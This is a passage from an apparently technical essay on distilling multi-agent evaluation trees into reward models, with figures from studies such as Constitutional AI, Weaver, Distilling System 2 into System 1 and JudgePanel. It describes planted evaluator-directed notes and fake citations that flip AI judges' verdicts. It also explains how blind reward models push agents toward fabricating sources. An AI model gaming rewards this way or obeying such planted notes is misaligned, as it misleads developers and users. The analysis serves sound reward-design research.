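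The agent's reward is the score, so the size of the gap between two designs' scores matters. Suppose the tree prefers A to B in 70% of its runs because A has a slightly better station layout, and prefers C to D in 99% because D has a tunnel that would flood. Training on soft labels pushes the gaps toward 0.85 and 4.6. With majority labels, both preferences count as equally decisive, and an agent trained on the resulting scores might gain as much from slightly improving a station layout as from preventing a flood.

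Developers lose the information about how the results split if they keep only the majority verdict. If they keep all ten results as separate hard labels, seven for A and three for B, the average loss is the same as with one label of 0.7. With a single run for each pair, the labels are noisier but still correct on average over many similar pairs.

But ten runs cost 150 dollars a pair at the earlier price of 15 dollars a verdict, and the resulting share is still typically off by about 14 percentage points. If all ten runs agree, the label is 1 and the gap again has no limit. One standard fix adds an imaginary run on each side, which turns ten out of ten into 11 out of 12 and sets the best gap at ln 11, about 2.4.

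Some trees give a probability in a single run. Weaver's formula does, and so does a language model at the root if developers read off the probability it assigns to each possible answer. These probabilities can be overconfident. For example, counting one checker twice raised a probability from 0.86 to 0.96. Training on the higher probability would push the reward model's score toward 3.2 instead of 1.8.

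The share of runs that prefer A also measures only how consistent the tree is. If no helper looks at construction work, all ten runs may favour the design that digs up the city centre. A tree that gives the same marks on every run will prefer a 7.1 to a 7.0 every time, just as it would prefer a 9 to a 2. When a tree already produces marks, training on the marks or their differences preserves the size of the gap, which is lost when training only on the winner.

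### When random errors cancel

The same output can get different verdicts on different days. The person at the root may be tired, or a helper's web search may happen to turn up a poor source. Write the verdict as *V* = *m* + ε, where *m* is the average verdict over many runs and ε is a random error that averages zero. The expected loss of a score *r* is then

E[(*r* − *V*)²] = (*r* − *m*)² + Var(ε).

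The second term does not depend on *r*, so the loss is smallest when *r* equals *m*. The model never receives *m*, but because it uses the same parameters for every output, it tends to give similar outputs similar scores, which settle near their average verdict. If a single verdict is typically off by 1.5 points, the average over 25 similar outputs is typically off by 0.3. A large model can also memorise each verdict together with its error, which is one reason developers stop training when the loss on held-out verdicts stops falling.

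As a result, a student can agree with people better than its teacher does. Suppose people agree on which output is better in every pair. In 90% of pairs, the tree leans the right way and picks the better output in 70% of its runs. In the other 10% it leans the wrong way and picks the better output in only 30% of its runs. A single run of the tree agrees with people

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%

of the time. A student that has learned which way the tree leans on each pair picks the tree's favourite every time, and so agrees with people on 90% of the pairs. On the pairs where the tree leans the wrong way, however, agreement falls from 30% to zero. Errors that the tree makes systematically do not average out, and the student makes them more reliably than the tree did.

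Averaging can also do harm when verdicts vary because a helper only sometimes finds a flaw. The research paper whose agent tested its method on its training data deserves a 1. Suppose a helper notices the flaw in 40% of the runs and the verdict is 1, while in the other 60% nobody notices and the verdict is 9. The average is 5.8, so a student trained on the scores will prefer this paper to an honest, mediocre one that always gets a 5. A student trained on comparisons will prefer it too, since it wins 60% of the time. Developers could deal with this before training, for example by running the tree several times and basing the label on any flaw that a person confirms.

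### Testing against a noisy standard

Noise also limits how often the student can agree with held-out verdicts. If the tree picks A in 70% of its runs, a perfect student picks A and agrees with a new run only 70% of the time. Two runs of the tree agree with each other even less often, 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. An agreement of 70% is therefore the best possible result on pairs like this one, but a poor result on pairs where the tree always gives the same verdict. The soft-label loss has a lower limit too, which is 0.61 in the table above.

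To interpret a test result, developers need to know how often the tree repeats its own verdicts, which they can measure by running it twice on part of the test set. They should also measure agreement separately on close and clear cases. A reward model with 80% agreement overall might disagree with the tree only on pairs where the tree itself is undecided, or it might disagree on a fifth of the clear ones, which is much worse.

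### Human and AI labels in the same model

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) combined several of these ideas to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They showed an AI model a conversation and two possible responses, and asked it which response was better according to one of 16 written principles. The probabilities it assigned to the two options became a soft label. They then trained a single reward model, which they called a preference model, on about 183,000 of these AI comparisons and about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness.

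The evaluator was one model making one judgement, so the tree had only a root. Bai and colleagues drew one of 16 principles at random for each pair, so the reward model learned something like an average over 16 ways of asking the question. They found it more robust than one trained with a single principle.

They also found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones, and thought this was because the soft labels were well calibrated, meaning that options given a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. The advantage mostly disappeared when the AI model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, because the reasoning usually ended firmly in favor of one response, with probabilities close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which keeps the target gap to at most ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41.

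That limit prevents extreme scores, but nearly every label still ends up at one end of the range or the other, so the labels can't separate close cases from clear ones. Repeating the reasoning several times and recording how often each answer comes up would recover some of that difference, but it would take several times as much reasoning.

A reward model trained on both human and AI labels combines helpfulness and harmlessness into one number. The human and AI comparisons mostly covered different kinds of conversation, so the two standards rarely conflicted on the same pair of responses. The score still determines how much added helpfulness makes up for a given amount of harm. That tradeoff probably depends on the number of comparisons of each kind and how extreme their labels were, as well as on anyone's view of how much harm a helpful answer may risk.

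### What a small model keeps of 33 checkers

Weaver comes closer to a real evaluation tree, because its verdicts combine separate judgements from an ensemble of 33 checkers, the largest of which have 72 billion parameters. Saad-Falcon and colleagues distilled the ensemble into ModernBERT-Large, a language model with 396 million parameters. The smaller model reads a question and an answer together and is trained with a cross-entropy loss to predict the ensemble's probability that the answer is right. These soft labels need no human annotation beyond the small set of known answers that the ensemble itself uses.

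Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured how often the student picked a correct answer, as they had for the ensemble, and varied the share of the data they used for training. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the chosen answer was correct, for two of the four question sets and on average over all four. For comparison, it includes the results of taking the first answer and of using the full ensemble.

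| Question set | First answer | Student, 5% of data | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% | Full ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78.0 | 78.4 | 80.7 | 83.9 | 88.2 | 91.4 | 93.4 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.9 | 42.6 | 46.8 | 52.7 | 63.1 | 71.8 | 73.2 |
| Average of four sets | 68.4 | 68.4 | 71.3 | 75.3 | 81.5 | 86.0 | 87.9 |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that the student captures 98.2% of the ensemble's performance. Their abstract gives 98.7%, which the blog post *Weaver* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen, 2025) describes as an upper figure, and the averages in the table work out at 97.8%. These figures make the student look better than it is, because always taking the first answer, which requires no ability to judge answers, achieves 78% of the ensemble's performance. A more demanding measure is how much of the ensemble's improvement over the first answer the student keeps.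 It keeps about 90% when trained on 80% of the data, 35% when trained on 20%, and none when trained on 5%.

The mathematics set has 500 questions with 100 answers each, so a 5% share is 2,500 labelled answers and an 80% share is 40,000. The results were still improving quickly between 50% and 80%, which suggests that the student would have gained from more data. A larger student might learn from fewer examples, but these results add to the doubt about whether 20,000 verdicts would be enough for transit designs.

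The best student was trained on 80% of the data and tested on the other 20%. If whole questions were held out, the student can judge answers to questions it has never seen. If only answers were held out, the student may have trained on 80 labelled answers to a question and then judged the remaining 20, many of which reach the same final result, so it could have relied on remembering which result the ensemble favoured. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe the distillation split only as 80:20. In a separate experiment on prompt wording, they grouped the answers by question before splitting to prevent this kind of leak. They may have done the same for the distillation, but until that is clear, the 98.2% is firm evidence only that a small model can store the ensemble's verdicts on familiar questions. Even if whole questions were held out, the result would cover only new questions from the same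 exam, because they trained a separate student for each task.

The student also did not outperform the full ensemble on any of the four sets, although a student can outperform a noisy teacher. One likely reason is that combining 33 checkers had already removed much of the random error. The checkers probably shared most of the error that remained.

Weighting the checkers' votes improved the distilled student as well as the ensemble that taught it. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also distilled an ensemble that gave every checker equal weight. With 80% of the data, its student averaged 82.5%, compared with 86.0% for the student of the weighted ensemble. The equal-weight ensemble scored 85.3% and the weighted one 87.9%.

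### What the savings figures count

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that the student reduces the computation for checking answers by 99.97%, comparing 33 models with one small one. The (reduction) is 97.3% when the total also includes writing the 100 answers to each question, because distillation does not reduce that computation. Writing and checking together take about 35 exaFLOPs per question with the full ensemble, where an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations. They take about 1 exaFLOP with the student, whose checking adds only 0.57% to the computation for writing.

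Neither figure includes the work of labelling the training data. Running the full ensemble on 80% of a set of answers and the student on the remaining 20% saves about a fifth of the checking. The saving approaches 99.97% only if the student scores far more answers than the ensemble labelled. In the transit example, the tree judges 1% of the designs, so distillation can save at most 99% of the work of producing verdicts.

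Picking the best of 100 answers is also easier than supplying a reward. To pick well, the student only needs to put a correct answer at the top, however badly it ranks the other 99. An agent in training receives a score for everything it writes, so errors anywhere in the ranking can affect it. PyTorch's *Supercharging LLMs Scalable RL with torchforge and Weaver* presents Weaver as a verifier that developers can plug into reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Strict Verification*, a Stanford course report, Saad-Falcon and Juravsky used distilled Weaver models to pair high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones, and trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters directly on these pairs. The training runs were unsuccessful, which they blamed on noise in the pairs, although their later analysis found that the data did contain a useful signal. A single course project with a very small agent cannot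 settle whether the method works, but it does show that a model can be good at picking answers without providing a good training signal.

### A reward model from debating agents

In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) carried out the whole process, including training an agent. The agent, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, was trained to write Chinese greetings for occasions such as the New Year or a friend's new car.

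Wei and colleagues used a panel of AI agents as their evaluation tree. One agent retrieved similar greetings that had been popular online. A second argued for the greeting being evaluated, citing its strengths, and a third argued against it, citing its weaknesses. A judge weighed the two arguments, and a final agent reviewed the judge's reasoning and could overrule it. The panel produced 7,896 pairs of a better and a worse greeting from 10,000 user requests. Wei and colleagues trained a reward model on 80% of these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss and kept the rest for testing.

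The panel correctly classified 87.6% of 2,000 test greetings, half of which had attracted many clicks and copies online and half few. It recognised only 7.4% of the popular ones without the agent that argued for strengths, and it accepted every greeting without the agent that argued for weaknesses. A reward model trained on either of these reduced panels would have learned to copy almost useless verdicts.

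As an alternative, Wei and colleagues used a language model as the judge, without a reward model. To improve the judge's instructions, one model wrote bad greetings that were hard to recognise as bad, the judge tried to spot them, and a third model analysed the judge's mistakes and suggested changes. The finished judge gave each of the agent's greetings a reward of 1 or 0. On the same 2,000 greetings, it was right 85.5% of the time.

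Human experts then rated greetings from the trained agents. Some agents had first learned to imitate good examples, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The figures are the percentages of greetings that the experts rated acceptable.

| Training of the agent | Common occasions | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 53.8 |
| Imitation only | 90.0 | 86.2 |
| Imitation, then reward model | 94.6 | 91.2 |
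| Imitation, then direct judge | 93.0 | 90.2 |
| Direct judge only | 95.0 | 92.4 |
| Reward model only | Training did not converge | Training did not converge |

Wei and colleagues concluded that the direct judge was the better source of reward, since it produced the best agent and did not need the long process of collecting pairs from the panel. But when both methods started from the same imitation-trained agent, the reward model did better by 1.6 and 1.0 points. All these differences are small. Every percentage is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests 500 greetings in each column, so 1.6 points would be eight greetings. The reward model's failure without imitation training is a more serious weakness, because a reward that works only for agents that already write well is less useful.

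The experiment does not show how much was lost through distillation, because the reward model and the direct judge also differed in whose standards they applied and in the kind of reward they gave. Separating these effects would require training another agent on rewards that come directly from the panel.

The panel's ratings of the finished agents are a partial check on the distillation. Training the imitation-trained agent against the reward model raised the share of its greetings that the panel accepted from 80.2% to 89.4% on ordinary requests, and from 92.0% to 92.2% on common occasions. This training evidently taught the agent much of what the panel valued, at least where the agent still had room to improve. But the panel accepted a larger share of greetings, 91.0% and 92.4% respectively, from the agent trained only with the direct judge and never against the reward model. The panel's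 verdicts may have helped to refine that judge's instructions, so the judge may not have been fully independent of the panel.

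## What a score given at once can and cannot reproduce

A reward model normally reads an output once and returns a number, while the evaluators in the tree may have spent ten minutes looking things up, rerunning code and arguing over the results. The reward model can fail to predict the tree's verdict because it lacks evidence the evaluators had, or because it has all the evidence but can't work through it in a single pass. Training on more verdicts doesn't supply the missing evidence, and it may do little to make up for the missing computation.

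### Evidence that the student never sees

Let *x* be everything the student reads, which is the request and the output. The verdict *V* also depends on what the helpers found elsewhere. Under the squared-error loss, the best score the student can give is the average verdict over all outputs that look the same to it:

*r*(*x*) = E[*V* | *x*],

and the loss that remains is Var(*V* | *x*), the spread of the verdicts among those outputs. Random errors in the verdicts leave the same kind of remainder. Here, though, the tree may be perfectly consistent, and the verdicts differ for good reasons that the student cannot see.

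Suppose an agent writes research reports, and a helper looks up every source they cite. The tree gives a report 1 if all its sources exist and 0 if any is fabricated. The student sees only the text. If 10% of similar-looking reports contain a fabricated source, the student minimizes its squared error by giving them all 0.9, the average verdict. Its average loss is then 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. Training on another 20,000 verdicts would make the estimate of 0.9 more precise but leave the loss at 0.09. With cross-entropy loss, the best prediction is also a 90% chance of passing. When the tree compares an honest report with a similar-looking one that has a fabricated source, it always picks the honest one, but the student can't reproduce that choice because it gives both reports the same score.

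An ordinary test may not reveal the problem. If developers count any score above 0.5 as a pass, the student agrees with the tree on 90% of held-out reports but catches none of the fabrications. Developers would notice this only if they measured agreement separately on the reports to which the tree gave a failing verdict.

The agent gains nothing by citing honestly, because an honest report and a fabricated one both score 0.9. Honest citation may even lower its score, since a real source often supports a weaker claim than the report needs, while an invented one can support exactly the right claim. If the student gives slightly higher scores to reports whose claims are strong and look well supported, training will push the agent towards fabrication, although the tree never approved a fabricated source.

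Partial clues can make the student more accurate and still reward the wrong thing. A language model may recognise famous papers from its training data. Suppose half of the reports cite only famous works and 2% of these contain a fabrication, while the other half cite obscure works and 18% contain one. The student then gives 0.98 to the first half and 0.82 to the second, and its average loss falls from 0.09 to about 0.084. The agent can now gain 0.16 by citing famous papers, whether or not they are relevant, and an honest report that relies on an obscure thesis scores lower by the same amount.

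The direct remedy is to give the student the missing evidence. Most outputs won't have the full set of helpers' notes, but a cheap helper can run on every one. If an automatic lookup costs one cent per report, 2,000,000 lookups cost 20,000 dollars, compared with 30 million for the full tree. The student would read each report together with a line such as "one source not found". This works for anything a program can check quickly, but not for a branch in which somebody telephones a transit engineer. To decide which helpers are worth keeping, developers could train one student with a helper's notes and one without, and compare how well they predict held-out verdicts.

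### Work that does not fit in one pass

Sometimes the student can read all the evidence it needs but has to do some work to reach the verdict. For example, a budget table may have a wrong total, or a proof may contain an error at line 40.

Language models are transformers, which pass a text through a fixed number of layers. A longer text gives each layer more to process but doesn't increase the number of operations that can follow one another. A tree has no such limit, since it can split a hard question again or add another round of checks. A reasoning judge can also carry out more steps in sequence, because each step can use what it has already written.

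*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) studies how much written steps add to what a transformer can solve. It starts from earlier proofs that a transformer without written steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, gates that can take majority votes, and a size that grows only polynomially with the input. If the number of written steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer can still solve only problems that need at most a logarithmic amount of memory. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the length, a transformer with a particular kind of normalisation can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one by one and updates a small memory. Without written steps, no transformer can do this for every automaton unless TC⁰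 equals NC¹, a class that most theorists think is larger, though nobody has proved it.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of combining many rearrangements of five objects, such as five cups shuffled according to a long list of instructions. Each step is easy for someone who writes down the order of the cups after every instruction. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and no written steps probably cannot find the final order for lists of every length. Li and colleagues show that with enough written steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of polynomial size can.

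Developers cannot use these results to determine whether a single-pass student can copy a particular tree. The results concern inputs of unlimited length, but reports have a maximum length. For any maximum, some network is large enough to compute every verdict in one pass. The theory does not determine whether that network is slightly larger than today's models or larger than any computer could hold.

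The theorems also describe what a model could compute with some setting of its parameters, but training may never find that setting. Adding up a column of figures is within TC⁰, yet a student trained only on verdicts may never learn to do it. On the other hand, the theorems are about getting every case right, and a student can do well without being right every time. If reports with wrong totals also tend to be badly written, it can predict most of the verdicts without adding anything up. Nobody knows which complexity class contains the problem of judging a transit design, so we need experiments to find out how much of the evaluation one pass can reproduce.

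### Distilling Branch-Solve-Merge in 2024

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tried the experiment on a small evaluation tree. Their "System 2" methods write intermediate text or call a model several times, and "System 1" is the same model answering directly. One of the System 2 methods was Branch-Solve-Merge, which scores two responses on separate criteria and merges the results. The teacher and the student were both Llama-2-70B-chat, so the student's network was as large as the one the teacher used in each call.

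1. Yu and colleagues ran the program on 19,672 pairs of responses from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations. They used no human labels.
2. They judged each pair in both orders and discarded it if the winner changed.
3. They trained Llama-2 on the remaining verdicts, without the criteria or the separate scores.

They then compared the judges' verdicts with human preferences on held-out Open Assistant pairs and on MT-Bench. The agreement columns show the percentage of verdicts that matched people's, and the reversal columns show the percentage that changed when the responses swapped places. Tokens are the word fragments a model writes.

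| Judge | Open Assistant: agreement | Reversals | MT-Bench: agreement | Reversals | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, direct | 32.0 | 56.7 | 28.1 | 80.9 | 4 |
| Llama-2, reasoning first | 45.2 | 37.7 | 58.9 | 30.8 | about 420 |
| Branch-Solve-Merge (teacher) | 49.1 | 30.4 | 64.5 | 21.1 | about 2,100 |
| Distilled student | 58.4 | 12.2 | 72.4 | 9.1 | 4 |
| GPT-4, reasoning first | 48.7 | 28.2 | 73.8 | 16.2 | about 580 |

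The student agreed with people more often than its teacher did, by 9 points on one test and 8 on the other, while writing four tokens instead of two thousand. Random errors in the teacher's verdicts probably averaged out in training. The filter also helped by removing verdicts that depended on the order of the responses. A judge that changes its verdict when the order changes is right in at most one of the two orders, so a more consistent judge will usually agree with people more often.

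Yu and colleagues did not report how often the student agreed with Branch-Solve-Merge, so the distillation error is unknown. A student that agrees more with people may be agreeing less with its tree. That was welcome here, but it could be a problem in a harder task, where the tree is supposed to detect what people miss.

They also trained two versions of the student, one to write the whole text of the merge step (a summary of the scores followed by the winner) and one to name only the winner. The label-only version, which appears to be the four-token student in the table, agreed with people more often in seven of MT-Bench's eight categories, averaging 72.2% against 69.3%. The gap was largest in mathematics, at 77.0% against 67.8%. Writing the summary may have lowered agreement because separate calls had originally produced the scores in it, and the student had to produce them itself as it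 wrote. A third student, trained in a similar way on Llama-2's own direct verdicts, averaged 60.7%, so most of the benefit came from the program's verdicts rather than from training on judgements in general.

The same method failed on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. Yu and colleagues had Llama-2 write ten worked solutions to each training problem, took the most common answer, and trained the student on 7,461 problem-answer pairs. About 57% of those answers were right. The original model solved 52.8% of the test problems when it wrote out its reasoning. The distilled student solved 7.1%, roughly the same as the original model when it answered at once after seeing eight examples (7.6%), so the training had taught it essentially nothing about how to reach a correct answer.

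The student did much better than the teacher at joining the last letters of two words, getting 98.0% right compared with the teacher's 44.5%. The same short rule solves every example, so the student could learn it despite the teacher's mistakes, particularly after a filter had kept only the teacher's majority answers. Without the filter, the student got 87.5% right. But each arithmetic problem needs its own sequence of steps, and the final number reveals very little about them. Yu and colleagues mention later work that removes the written steps gradually during training. This works much better than removing them all at once, though still not as well as writing them out.

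The arithmetic test required solutions, while a reward model has to give verdicts. But judging whether 47 is the right answer takes much the same calculation, unless something else in the response shows whether it is correct. Llama-2 is also far less capable than current models, which may be able to do more arithmetic in one pass.

### Current single-pass judges

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested 14 recent models that take a question about a text and return a probability for each possible answer, in one pass and without writing anything. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, puts ordinary reward models in the same broad class. None of the 14 is known to be distilled from an evaluation tree. Subramanian describes the training data of only one, Kev-4B, which learned from classification datasets, rule-following records, consumer complaints and software-tool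 data, with no human preferences. The results show what general-purpose single-pass judges can do, but a student trained on one tree's verdicts might do better on the outputs that tree judges.

The table gives accuracy on three tests. In JudgeBench, one response in each pair is objectively correct; in LLMBar, one response in each pair follows the instructions better; and in RewardBench 2, the model must pick the best of four responses. A model "without reasoning" had to give its verdict straight away.

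| Judge | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 single-pass judges, lowest to highest | 66.6–84.6 | 64.0–88.5 | 57.3–87.0 |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 84.4 | 87.8 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 93.1 | 89.6 | 87.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 |
| Kev-4B, asked which response is better | 66.6 | 71.8 | 57.3 |
| Kev-4B, with a checklist | 68.3 | 81.1 | 71.0 |
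| Qwen3.5-4B without reasoning | 65.6 | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning | 84.0 | 84.7 | 85.0 |

The best single-pass judge is 3 points behind the best reasoning judge on LLMBar, 1.5 points behind on RewardBench 2, and 10 points behind on JudgeBench, where a judge often has to work out which answer is right. Reasoning seems to add nothing on questions of taste. When Subramanian compared scores with human ratings of helpfulness, Opus with reasoning did no better than much smaller models. Six of the single-pass judges correlated slightly better with those ratings than any model that writes text (0.45 to 0.50, against 0.43 to 0.44), but those differences are within the margin of error.

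The last four rows come from an experiment that holds model size constant. Kev-4B and Qwen3.5-4B both have about 4 billion parameters and share a base model. For the checklist, Kev-4B answered separate yes-or-no questions about each response. Six were general questions on topics such as correctness and completeness, and a language model wrote three to six more for each request, much like the branch step of an evaluation tree. Without reasoning, the two models did about equally well on JudgeBench. When Qwen3.5-4B could write up to 4,000 tokens before answering, its accuracy rose to 84.0%, 15.7 points above Kev-4B's accuracy with the checklist.

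Subramanian concludes that the small judge's deficit comes mainly from its lack of reasoning, not its size. That is reasonable for this pair of models, since going from 4 to 9 billion parameters added at most 3 points to Kev's accuracy. But the best single-pass judges reach 84.6%, matching the 4B model with full reasoning, and one with 27 billion parameters reaches 83.7%. A large, well-trained network can apparently match in one pass the accuracy that a small one reaches after writing about 3,300 tokens. Training also matters among models of similar size. Another model from the same base family, with 4.5 billion parameters, scored 72.3% with the checklist.

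Reasoning took a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop, about 170 times as long as the 0.70 seconds Kev-4B took when asked once which response was better. But it took only about 30 times as long as the checklist that scored 68.3%, which needed 2.1 seconds per response, or about 4 seconds per pair. Reasoning might have helped more if the model had always been allowed to finish. In 63% of the JudgeBench cases, it ran out of tokens and had to answer anyway. It was right in 82.8% of those cases, compared with 86.0% of the cases where it stopped by itself.

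The checklist raised accuracy on LLMBar by 8 to 17 points for four of the weaker single-pass judges. It made no significant difference for the five strongest, with one exception on another test. Splitting an evaluation into explicit questions seems to help a student that cannot split it internally, and a strong student may already do so.

Some weaknesses varied widely between judges. Subramanian added a note to the wrong response, addressed to the evaluator, claiming that the response had already been verified as correct. The note reversed fewer than 5% of the correct verdicts of five single-pass judges, but between 17% and 49% for the other nine. It reversed 77% for Qwen3.5-4B, which writes text, when that model answered without reasoning. An agent in training produces many variants of its outputs, so a judge whose verdicts such notes can reverse would be a poor reward model. The single-pass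 judges also lost 13 to 33 points of accuracy when the worse response was the more elaborate one, compared with 11 for GPT-5.6 without reasoning.

Jev, the best of the single-pass judges, gave trustworthy probabilities, which is useful when the score becomes a reward. Its stated confidence differed from its actual success rate by 2 percentage points on average, compared with 4 to 9 for the judges that write text.

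### Doing the hard work once per request

If a judge cannot solve a problem in one pass, another model can solve it first. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one short reference answer for each request, with reasoning, and then asked each single-pass judge whether the response's final answer agreed with it. On JudgeBench, 11 of the 14 judges scored between 90.3% and 93.4% with this method, statistically level with the reasoning judges. Kev-4B rose from 66.6% to 88.0%.

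Everything in the reference can be worked out from the question alone, but doing so takes many steps. With the reference, the judge only has to compare two short answers. Comparing final answers also removed the preference for elaborate responses in the two judges for which Subramanian reports the result.

The arrangement suits reinforcement learning because an agent often writes many outputs for the same request, and all of them can share one reference. In a test of picking a correct response out of 16, one reference and 16 calls to Jev cost about half a cent, compared with 8.3 cents for having GPT-5.6 reason about all 16. Accuracy was about the same, at 90.8% and 91.2%. Without a reference, the best single-pass judge reached 79.3%.

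Judging with a reference only works where there is one right answer. On RewardBench 2, where many requests have no single right answer, 11 of the 14 judges did worse with a reference than with the checklist. On the part that tests precise instruction following, Kev-4B's score fell from 50% to 28%.

A transit design has no reference answer either, but a tree could still prepare some material once per city, such as a flood map or a forecast of passenger numbers, for the student to read with every design. The tree would then have done some of the calculation that all the designs share, leaving the student to judge what is particular to each one. Subramanian's experiments don't test this version.

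### Long outputs

Evaluation trees are meant for long outputs, which single-pass judges have more trouble evaluating. Subramanian tested judges on 243 pairs of responses to requests with 4,000 to 64,000 tokens of material. The best single-pass judges were right 70.8% of the time, compared with 82.7% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning. Kev-4B scored 78% on the shortest inputs, about 20 points less when the length doubled, and 44% on the nine longest inputs it could process.

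The lack of written reasoning cannot explain most of this gap. GPT-5.6 scored 81.3% without reasoning, almost as high as with it, and Opus 5.5 scored only 71.8% with reasoning. Finding the relevant passage in a long text may be the harder part, and models differ in how well they do it. Subramanian suggests selecting the relevant passages before consulting a small judge. A helper could do this for a student, but the student would never see any evidence the helper left out.

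Single-pass judges did better on records of agents doing web tasks. The best single-pass judge ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 92% of the time, the same as GPT-5.6 with reasoning, and Opus did so 93% of the time. All the judges were poor at noticing unintended side effects that agents had caused.

### Students that write out the evaluation

Developers can also train the student to reason before it gives a score. *JudgePanel* trains Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, to write out an entire panel discussion by itself. Training has three stages, and an optional fourth adapts the model to a new subject.

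1. **Panel discussions.** Several strong models judge pairs of chatbot responses. Each gives its own evaluation and a confidence rating. If they disagree, they read each other's evaluations and may revise their verdicts, and a final judge decides if they still cannot agree.
2. **Imitation.** The 14B model learns to write the whole transcript, playing every speaker in turn, and then the verdict.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model practises on more evaluations and earns a reward with four parts, for a correct verdict, for discussion in which speakers change their minds productively, for discussing only when it helps, and for keeping to the format. There is a penalty when the discussion talks a correct majority into a wrong verdict. The weights of the four parts shift during training towards whichever is furthest from its target.
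4. **Adaptation.** A further round of training uses 200 to 500 labelled examples from the new subject.

*JudgePanel* compares several ways of training the same model. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of judges, and on RM-Bench, the test with subtle errors.

| Training of Qwen3-14B | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 86.2 | 72.3 |
| Verdicts only | 87.8 | 76.3 |
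| One judge's reasoning | 88.1 | 77.6 |
| Independent evaluations and a vote | 88.5 | 78.6 |
| Panel discussions | 89.5 | 83.8 |
| Panel discussions, then reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 87.5 |
| *The panel itself* | *94.5* | *not reported* |

Students trained on the panel's discussions scored 7.5 points higher on RM-Bench than students trained on bare verdicts, but less than 2 points higher on RewardBench. Training on a single judge's reasoning added almost nothing on either test. By contrast, Yu and colleagues' student did best when trained on labels alone. The difference may lie in the text the students learned to write. The panel's speakers examine particular steps in the responses and answer each other, so later text can build on earlier text, whereas the Branch-Solve-Merge summary in Yu and colleagues' study mostly restated scores. The models and tests also differ, so these results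 don't establish whether learning to write out reasoning helps in general.

Without adaptation, the student judge scored 74.5% on JudgeBench, compared with 67.1% for the best of the other judges tested, which has 70 billion parameters. *JudgePanel* compares the student with the panel on only two tests. On RewardBench, the panel was right in 94.5% of cases and the student in 91.3%. On PPE, a set of human preferences on which every judge scored below 50%, the panel scored 46.3% and the student 45.6%. *JudgePanel* does not report how often the two gave the same verdict, but their RewardBench scores imply that they disagreed on between 3% and 14% of the pairs in that test.

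The student also learned from only some of the panel's verdicts. The original data contained 20,000 pairs with human labels, and *JudgePanel* kept only the discussions whose verdict matched the label, about 8,500 of them. If the panel judged all the pairs, it disagreed with the human label on more than half of them. This is less surprising than it sounds, because people's preferences between chatbot responses vary and a tie was also a possible verdict. The reinforcement learning stage then rewarded the student for matching correct labels, so the student was trained to argue like the panel but to predict human verdicts. Where people cannot judge the outputs, developers would have no such labels to filter with. They would have to train on every verdict or keep only those that the tree repeats, which selects for consistency and may preserve a consistent mistake.

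A panel can also reach the correct verdict through unsound discussion. *JudgePanel* includes a sample transcript in which three speakers compare two short programs. Program B is better because it contains a necessary check that A lacks. The first speaker instead argues that A mishandles negative numbers, although A skips them. The second speaker, who had preferred A, switches to B and cites this false argument. The panel reaches the right verdict unanimously and with maximum confidence. A filter on verdicts would keep this transcript, and a student trained on it would learn to change its position in response to confident false claims.

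*JudgePanel* offers some evidence that the student's own discussions help it reach the right verdict. When a speaker changed its vote, the final verdict was right in 91.0% of cases on RewardBench and 85.7% on RM-Bench, which *JudgePanel* compares with the 50% expected from random changes. But the student is right about equally often overall, at 91.3% and 87.5%. Testing whether the discussion corrects mistakes would require comparing the speakers' first votes with the final verdict on the same pairs.

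Writing everything out also removes much of the time saved by using a student. The student needed 1.5 minutes for 100 evaluations and the panel 2.9 minutes, though the panel's models had 260 billion parameters in total and would need far more hardware. At the student's rate, 2,000,000 evaluations would take 500 hours, unless several copies ran in parallel. A reasoning student may also have to write its evaluation several times to show how close a case is, while a single-pass student trained on soft labels can show this with one score.

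Longer reasoning cannot give a judge evidence it does not have. Subramanian also tested judges on pairs in which an invented book reference, quotation or web address had been added to the worse response. The fake citations changed about 30% of the verdicts of every large model that writes text, including Opus 5.5 with reasoning, and between 17% and 25% of the verdicts of Kev-4B, which writes nothing. A student with a search tool could look up the sources, but it would have to run a search every time it gave a score.

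## What the score leaves out and what it inherits

A distilled reward model can predict the tree's average verdict almost perfectly and still lose information the tree had. Suppose ten evaluators judge whether a transit design should pass. If each thinks there is a 50% chance that it is good enough, the average is 0.5. The average is also 0.5 if five are certain it should pass and five are certain it should fail. In the first case, somebody should gather more evidence. In the second, more evidence may not change anything, because the evaluators may disagree about whether a faster line justifies closing ten small stations.

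### Evaluators who disagree

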